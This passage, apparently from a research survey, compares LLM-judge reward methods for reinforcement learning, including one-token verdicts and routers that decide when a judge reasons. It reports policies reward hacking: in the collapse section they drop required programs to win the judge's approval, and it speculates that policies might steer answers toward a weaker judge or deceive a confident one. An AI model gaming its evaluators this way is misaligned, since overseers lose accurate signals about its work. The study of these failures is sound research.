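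The evaluators also scored five qualities from 1 to 3, and the policy trained with the judge alone had a clearer lead in these scores. It averaged 2.65 for creativity, compared with 2.42 for the policy trained with example greetings and the reward model. The examples may have made that policy less inventive. The judge's main advantage was that it could train a policy without them.

A yes/no reward provides less training signal as the policy improves. If 95% of greetings pass, all eight in a group will pass about two-thirds of the time, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. This judge was also lenient. On 2,000 greetings labelled by how often users clicked and copied them, it accepted 97.7% of the good ones and about 27% of the bad ones.

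#### Whether the judge was cheaper

Wei and colleagues call the judge more efficient because it needs no preference data or separate model. They base this on the number of steps in each process and don't compare runtimes or prices. The judge also has to evaluate every greeting during training, while the finished reward model needs only one quick pass for each.

By a rough estimate, the judge could need more calls overall. The policy made five passes through 3,200 training requests, with eight rollouts per request on each pass, which makes 128,000 calls to the judge. Running four agents on two candidate greetings for each of the 10,000 requests would take 80,000 calls. The judge's calls may be shorter, and building its prompt takes resources too, so this estimate doesn't settle which method uses fewer resources. The reward model has the advantage if a team plans several training runs, because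 the team can reuse it.

### A verdict of one token

Judges can also give one-token verdicts throughout training. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on mathematics problems only. Their paper first appeared in April 2026 as *Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*. It is another comparison case, because the judge reads one solution at a time. The prompt asks whether the solution is correct, and the program reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token:

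u = (log p(Yes) − log p(No)) / τ

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

The constant τ controls how strongly the reward responds to the judge's confidence. If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the reward is 0.75 with τ = 1 and 0.9 with τ = 0.5. The program sets rewards below a fixed threshold to zero.

The researchers first tested whether different judging methods gave a correct solution a higher reward than a wrong one. The table shows accuracy and runtime on one GPU. The judge was Qwen3-8B for the school problems and Qwen3.5-9B for the AIME competition problems.

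| Method | School problems | Time | AIME | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 88.0% | 49 s | 94.9% | 34 s |
| Score from 1 to 10 with a rubric | 74.5% | 152 s | 71.8% | 117 s |
| Score from 1 to 10 with a correct solution | 86.5% | 360 s | 95.0% | 153 s |

One-token verdicts were three to seven times faster than the other methods. The speedup is limited because the judge still has to read each solution. The accuracy comparison favours the one-token method because equal rewards counted as errors, and whole-number scores are often equal while probabilities almost never are. The rubric was the same for every problem of a given type, so it could not list what a particular solution needed.

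Shen and colleagues then trained several small policies. The table shows how many school problems a 125-million-parameter policy solved after training with different rewards.

| Source of the reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 21.8% |
| Known answers to 7,356 problems | 30.5% |
| One-token judge, same problems | 29.2% |
| One-token judge, 385,000 other problems | 33.1% |
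| GPT-4's answers to those 385,000 problems | 36.0% |

On the same problems, training with the judge worked almost as well as training with the known answers. It worked better with many more problems, which nobody had to solve first. Training on GPT-4's answers beat using the judge alone, although the paper states that it does worse than the proposed rewards. The judge did better only when combined with a separate reward model, reaching 40.7%.

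The gain was smaller for a policy with 6.7 billion parameters, close to the judge's size. Adding the judge to known answers raised the policy's score from 69.1% to 70.4%. On AIME, a 0.6-billion-parameter policy averaged 12.4% over three years' problems before training, 15.6% with the judge alone and 17.5% with both the judge and known answers.

#### What one token leaves out

Training with the judge alone sometimes collapsed, and the collapse was quick once it began. The school problems required a short program as the solution, but some policies learned to write no program, or one that only returned a number. The judge rewarded these solutions more highly than reasonable but incorrect programs.

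Basing part of the reward on known answers prevented the collapse. Shen and colleagues also tried telling the policy to show its reasoning and giving zero reward to programs shorter than four lines. These rules sometimes left every solution with a reward of zero, and they made training worse in runs that had no such problem. Essay writing has no known answers that could stabilise training.

A one-token judge also gives no reasons for its verdicts. A written explanation might have shown that the judge was overlooking the missing program, or that the prompt was unclear. Researchers can ask for an explanation afterwards, but it may not describe what produced the verdict. One compromise that takes little extra compute is to request written reasons for a small random sample of verdicts throughout training.

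The method isn't limited to single answers. For pairs, Lee and colleagues read the probabilities of two verdict tokens. Averaging these over a group would give a win rate that reflects the judge's confidence. In *RRC*, however, using a judge's probability as the reward lost most of the benefit of a more accurate judge.

### Long reasoning for some comparisons only

Reasoning may be worth the extra computation for only some comparisons. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with and without reasoning, on three benchmarks of paired answers. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and programming. It helped little with safety and knowledge questions and sometimes made the verdicts worse, for example by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

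They then trained a small network, called a router, to decide for each pair whether the judge should reason. The router's input is a numerical summary of the request and both answers. They trained it to maximise the number of correct verdicts while keeping average compute within a set limit. To prepare it for unfamiliar requests, they gave extra weight to examples where its choices led to wrong verdicts or high compute use.

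On data like its training examples, the router matched or beat the accuracy of reasoning about every pair, with about half the compute. On the three benchmarks, which it had not seen in training, it also did better than randomly choosing the same number of pairs to reason about. With four times the compute of immediate verdicts, its average accuracy was about 1 point higher than that of the best competing router.

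Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with these verdicts. Their accuracy results suggest that reasoning adds little outside mathematics and programming, but training with the Meta and Yale judges that answered immediately led to reward hacking on general requests. A policy might also learn to write answers that the router sends to the weaker judge, which answers immediately.

Skipping reasoning on comparisons that look easy may be a mistake. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained themselves first with judges that gave only a verdict. Without explanations, many judges became less consistent even when one answer was clearly better. On hard comparisons, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly.

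Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested selective judging while training a policy. A fast pairwise reward model estimates how much better one answer is than the other and how unfamiliar the pair is compared with the model's training data. The program sends unfamiliar pairs to a strong reasoning judge, which picks a winner or declares a tie. An answer's advantage is its average estimated lead over the other answers in its group.

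The reasoning judge can be far more accurate on difficult pairs. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 46.6% of the time, compared with 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1. With the same number of judge calls, sending the judge unfamiliar pairs led to better accuracy and policies than sending it random pairs.

This also partly protects against the reward model going stale. As the policy's answers move away from the reward model's training data, more pairs should count as unfamiliar and go to the judge. The number of judge calls would then rise during training unless the program also raised the threshold.

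Xu and colleagues chose not to select pairs for being close. A stronger judge can make up for gaps in the reward model's training data, but it has little to add when two answers are nearly equal, because people may disagree about which is better. They therefore didn't test the simpler plan of reasoning at length only when a quick verdict is near 50%.

That plan could cut the judge's output from 7.0 million tokens to about 1.8 million if a quarter of the 7,168 comparisons in the earlier example needed 982 tokens of reasoning and the rest needed only one token. The reduction would probably shrink as the policy's answers grew more alike and more comparisons became close. The plan would also miss deceptive answers that the quick judge confidently prefers, so the program should also send a random sample of confident verdicts to the reasoning judge.
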